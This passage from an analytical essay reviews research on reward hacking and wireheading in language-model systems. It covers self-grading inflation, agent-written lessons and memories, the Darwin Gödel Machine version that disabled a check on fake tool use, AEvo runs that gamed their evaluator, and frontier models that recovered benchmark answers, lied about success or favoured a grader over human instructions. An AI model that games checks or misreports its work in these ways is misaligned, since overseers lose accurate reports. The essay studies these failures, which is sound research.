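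Chess is a harder case for the essay. In the discussion below it, the author expected that the policy network of AlphaZero, a system much like Leela, wasn't doing search, though less confidently than in other cases. Cruz's evidence of two lines counts only slightly against this. Comparing two lines is far less search than considering tens of thousands of positions, as the search AlphaZero runs outside the network does, and the network learned by imitating the results of such a search. One commenter had predicted that networks would learn many heuristics and use them to make a small amount of search efficient, which seems closest to what researchers have found in Leela.

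John Wentworth objected that the essay's idea of search was too narrow. He defines a search process as one that takes in almost any problem and returns a good solution, mostly by using general tricks rather than by trying candidates one at a time. Such a process would be less wasteful than the essay assumes. But the Sokoban findings don't support his view either, because the network's weights encode how boxes move in Sokoban, and nobody has shown that the network could apply the same mechanism to another kind of problem.

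The exception for mazes matters most for a part that exploits its credit. Search is useful in Sokoban because every level is new, whereas H59 had a single, fixed loophole. Researchers could train a network as small as the Sokoban one in an environment where the flaw in the credit rule moves between episodes, then examine the weights to see whether gradient descent had produced a search for credit.

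## Recent AI systems that can change their own scores

In Eurisko, heuristics wrote new heuristics, and Lenat looked over the results each morning. In some recent systems, a language model produces answers, rules or code and also grades them or can edit software that affects the grade.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

*Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task, which is close to what Skalse and colleagues call reward tampering. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested for it in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence.

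In the Control condition, the reward was an external measure of accuracy. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade was the reward.

Llama's summaries changed the most. In the Selfgrade condition, their reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while their accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy, which Africa and Ting call grade inflation, reached 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition. But it was 0.55 in the Honest condition, so control over the reward explains only part of it. For arithmetic and film reviews, the gap in the Honest condition was near zero or negative.

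Inflation is hard to compare across tasks. The accuracy of a summary was its ROUGE score, which measures how much of its wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores low, so even a fair grade for it looks inflated. Grades also stop at 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. Inflation for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition was about 0.20, which is the maximum for a model that gets 80 percent of them right. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make inflation more attractive, but these measurement problems could explain much of the difference.

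They also prove that inflation is the best policy under their assumptions. If a grade of 1 is always available and honest work earns at most $r < 1$, each honest step earns at least $1 - r$ less than inflating the grade would. This establishes which policy earns the most reward, but not how a model comes to adopt it.

The training method didn't require the model to work this out. After each output, the training program compared the reward with a running average. If the reward was higher, it made the whole output more likely, both the answer and the grade. Suppose a model gives itself 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, so the average is 0.8. Outputs graded 1 are 0.2 above average and the others 0.2 below, whether or not the answers are right. Soon the model gives itself 1 almost every time, which requires only a fixed habit of writing "1". The average then approaches 1, and the answers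 get almost no further feedback.

Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat task performance and grade inflation as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing in the Selfgrade condition, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

### Lessons that an agent writes for itself

Many agents built on language models write short lessons after a task, which go into the prompt on later tasks, so their behaviour can change while the model's weights stay fixed. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, studied collections of such lessons, called *playbooks*. In ACE, one of the two systems they tested, a component called the Reflector reads the record of each task, writes new lessons, and tags the lessons used in that task as helpful or harmful.

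One lesson was for the agent to always give a concrete answer when finishing a task, but many of the tasks expected no answer. With lessons like this in its prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0 percent of those tasks, compared with 37.5 percent without them. The Reflector still tagged the lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Every task ended with the step the lesson was about, so the lesson could be tagged every time.

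This is the closest modern parallel to H59, with two differences. The Reflector wrote the lesson's tags, not the lesson itself, and the tags didn't affect whether the lesson survived, because ACE never deletes lessons. To test whether the tags could be used for pruning, Pham and colleagues cut four harmful playbooks to 40 percent of their length, keeping the lessons with the best tags. Three were still harmful.

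The same procedure could also produce very different playbooks. In one setting, the agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with playbooks from three runs that differed only in task order and random sampling. It scored 78.4 without a playbook.

Pham and colleagues replaced the tags with an experiment. They sorted the lessons into eight blocks, included each block at random in half of the practice tasks, and compared the agent's success with and without it. This estimates a block's difference credit, averaged over random combinations of the other blocks. With $n$ practice tasks, the variance of the estimate is about $4\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of success within a task. For pass-or-fail tasks, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, so 400 practice tasks give a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. They tested blocks because a single lesson rarely has an effect that large.

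Average success was 66.9 with the method, 54.1 with no playbook, and 53.8 when the agent itself decided which lessons to keep. The method also chooses the best of several playbooks, so better credit assignment may account for only part of the improvement.

Other memory systems give credit for being present at a success. *BrainMem* (2026) gives each of an agent's guidelines a score of

$$\text{utility} = 0.7\,\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + 0.3\,\min\left(\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{10},\, 1\right)$$

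where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of episodes in which the agent applied the guideline. Suppose the agent applies a useless guideline in ten easy tasks and succeeds in nine, as it would have done anyway. The guideline scores 0.90, which is high enough to protect it from deletion. A guideline that raises the number of successes in ten hard tasks from one to five scores only 0.50.

*Leto* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its design, where all the memories supplied for a response share the credit for its outcome. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) proposes checking whether the agent acted on a memory before asking whether the memory helped. This check would catch memories the agent ignored, but a language model still has to judge the effect of the others.

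A stored answer can also benefit from an inaccurate grade. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save each answer with a grade, which they usually assign themselves, and reuse the answer for similar questions. Suppose a memory holds 90 right answers graded 1 and 10 wrong answers graded 0, and the chance of retrieving an answer with grade $Q$ is proportional to $e^{2Q}$. Wrong answers then make up 1.5 percent of retrievals. If the agent grades them 0.8 instead of 0, their share rises to 6.9 percent. Even if retrieval ignores the grades, an agent that sees a high grade next to an answer may trust that answer more.

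A more capable grader didn't fix this, because it tended to make the same mistakes as the original. But the self-graded memories still helped overall. On BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, the agent scored 52.4 percent without a memory, 54.0 percent with self-graded memories, and 56.9 percent when the researchers corrected the grades without using the right answers.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

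*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that, like Eurisko, edits its own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents that all use a language model with fixed weights. In each round, the program picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants, and has that agent write a modified version of itself. The program tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

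In a side experiment, the researchers used the program to fix a fault in which the language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool, for example to run tests, when it hadn't. They scored each version on how well it avoided this in three coding tasks, and ran the program for 150 rounds. Version 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Version 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but the second had stopped the researchers' check from detecting the fault without fixing it. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, that modification went against explicit instructions, and they caught it because the program records every change.

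Version 114 got its perfect score from an edit its parent made. We don't know whether the parent intended to defeat the check. The comments in the edited code give a harmless reason for the change, so the language model may have broken the check by accident while tidying up.

Some evidence suggests that it did use information about the check, though. The researchers found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when agents could read the checking code. If the edits were blind, being able to read the code wouldn't make a difference. But the researchers give no counts, and version 114 appeared in a run where the checking code was hidden.

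*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEvo, a system in which one agent revises the instructions and tools that another agent uses to write candidate programs. A protective wrapper keeps the evaluator out of reach of both agents and records every candidate. In one task, the agents had to make a piece of code run in as few processor cycles as possible. The full system reached 1,138 cycles without reward hacking. When the researchers removed the wrapper, two of three runs ended in reward hacking and produced no valid result, while the third reached 1,167 cycles.

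The paper doesn't describe how these two runs gamed the score or say that they altered the evaluator. The sample is also very small. None of the four runs with the wrapper involved reward hacking, but only one of them used the full system, and the other three lacked another component. If the wrapper made no difference, both cases of reward hacking would still fall among the three runs without it one time in seven. Removing the wrapper also removed the organized record of earlier attempts, so we can't attribute the difference to the exposed evaluator alone.

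Designers of such systems now often include something like Lenat's protected layer. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that can edit its tools and instructions but not the program that verifies its work. The agent must also predict which failures each edit will fix and what it might break, and the next round of tests determines whether the edit stays. Such protection has limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the rules for choosing parents, but it could change code that its score depended on.

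### How common reward hacking has become

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews recent cases for MIRI. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. Cursor, a coding software company, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Transluce, a research group, examined coding transcripts from outside formal tests and rated nearly 2 percent of them as severe misconduct, such as lying about success or weakening oversight.

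These percentages measure different behaviours in different kinds of run, so we can't combine them into one rate. Reward hacking is clearly common in tests of recent models, but the review finds no consistent relation between a model's capability and how often it reward hacks. In Cursor's data, more capable models generally cheated more, except among GPT models. Another benchmark showed the same pattern, except among Claude models, and on a third, more capable models reward hacked less.

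Some of the behaviour in the review doesn't require reasoning about a score. Several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often. OpenAI had trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, using a reward model that gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. It then trained newer models on some of those outputs, and they picked up the habit. The habit spread because it scored well, much as H59 did.

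Other cases look much more deliberate. In one benchmark, 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included written reasoning that justified the exploit. Justifying one exploit doesn't show that the model compared several, but OpenAI models in training wrote about looking for the "simplest hack", which suggests at least some comparison.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, come closer to the closed-bridge test. In 18 runs, the model tried to identify the benchmark and recover its answers, and it succeeded in two. A model's weights don't normally change during an evaluation, so training couldn't have introduced new strategies between steps. Any adaptation within a run had to come from the model's own processing.

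### A model that reasons and a rule that doesn't

| Study | What gained | What selected it | Did it compare options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Ting | A habit of giving high grades | Reinforcement learning | Not necessary, and not tested |
| Pham and colleagues | A written lesson | The Reflector's tags, when used for pruning | No: it is a sentence |
| Asadolahi and colleagues | A wrong answer in memory | Retrieval, and trust in its grade | No: it is a record |
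| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Version 114 | Choice of parents, partly by score | Unknown: its parent made the edit |
| Zhang, Gu and colleagues | Candidates in two runs | A search guided by the score | Unknown: the method of gaming isn't described |

The main difference from H59 is that a language model can represent a score, predict what would raise it and choose accordingly. If it does this internally, in a way that passes the four-part test for search, it is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, though the things it writes are not necessarily optimizers.

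Suppose a model knows how lessons earn tags. It considers several lessons, predicts that one about the last step of every task would earn the most tags, and adds it to the playbook. The model has done what the forecasting version of H59 does. But the lesson itself, like the threshold version, makes no predictions, and a model that never thought about tags could have written the same lesson.

If someone deletes the lesson, a model that is trying to earn tags can write another one. Researchers could test whether a model is trying to earn tags by changing which lessons earn them and telling the model about the change before it receives any tags under the new rule. If its next lessons fit the new rule, the model must be using information about the score, because no selection has yet happened under that rule.

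OpenAI and Apollo Research tried something similar on a whole model, in a study that Rogero describes. They fine-tuned o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then gave it tasks where human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on. Its beliefs about the score therefore seem to influence what it does, though it could follow those beliefs without comparing different ways to satisfy the grader.
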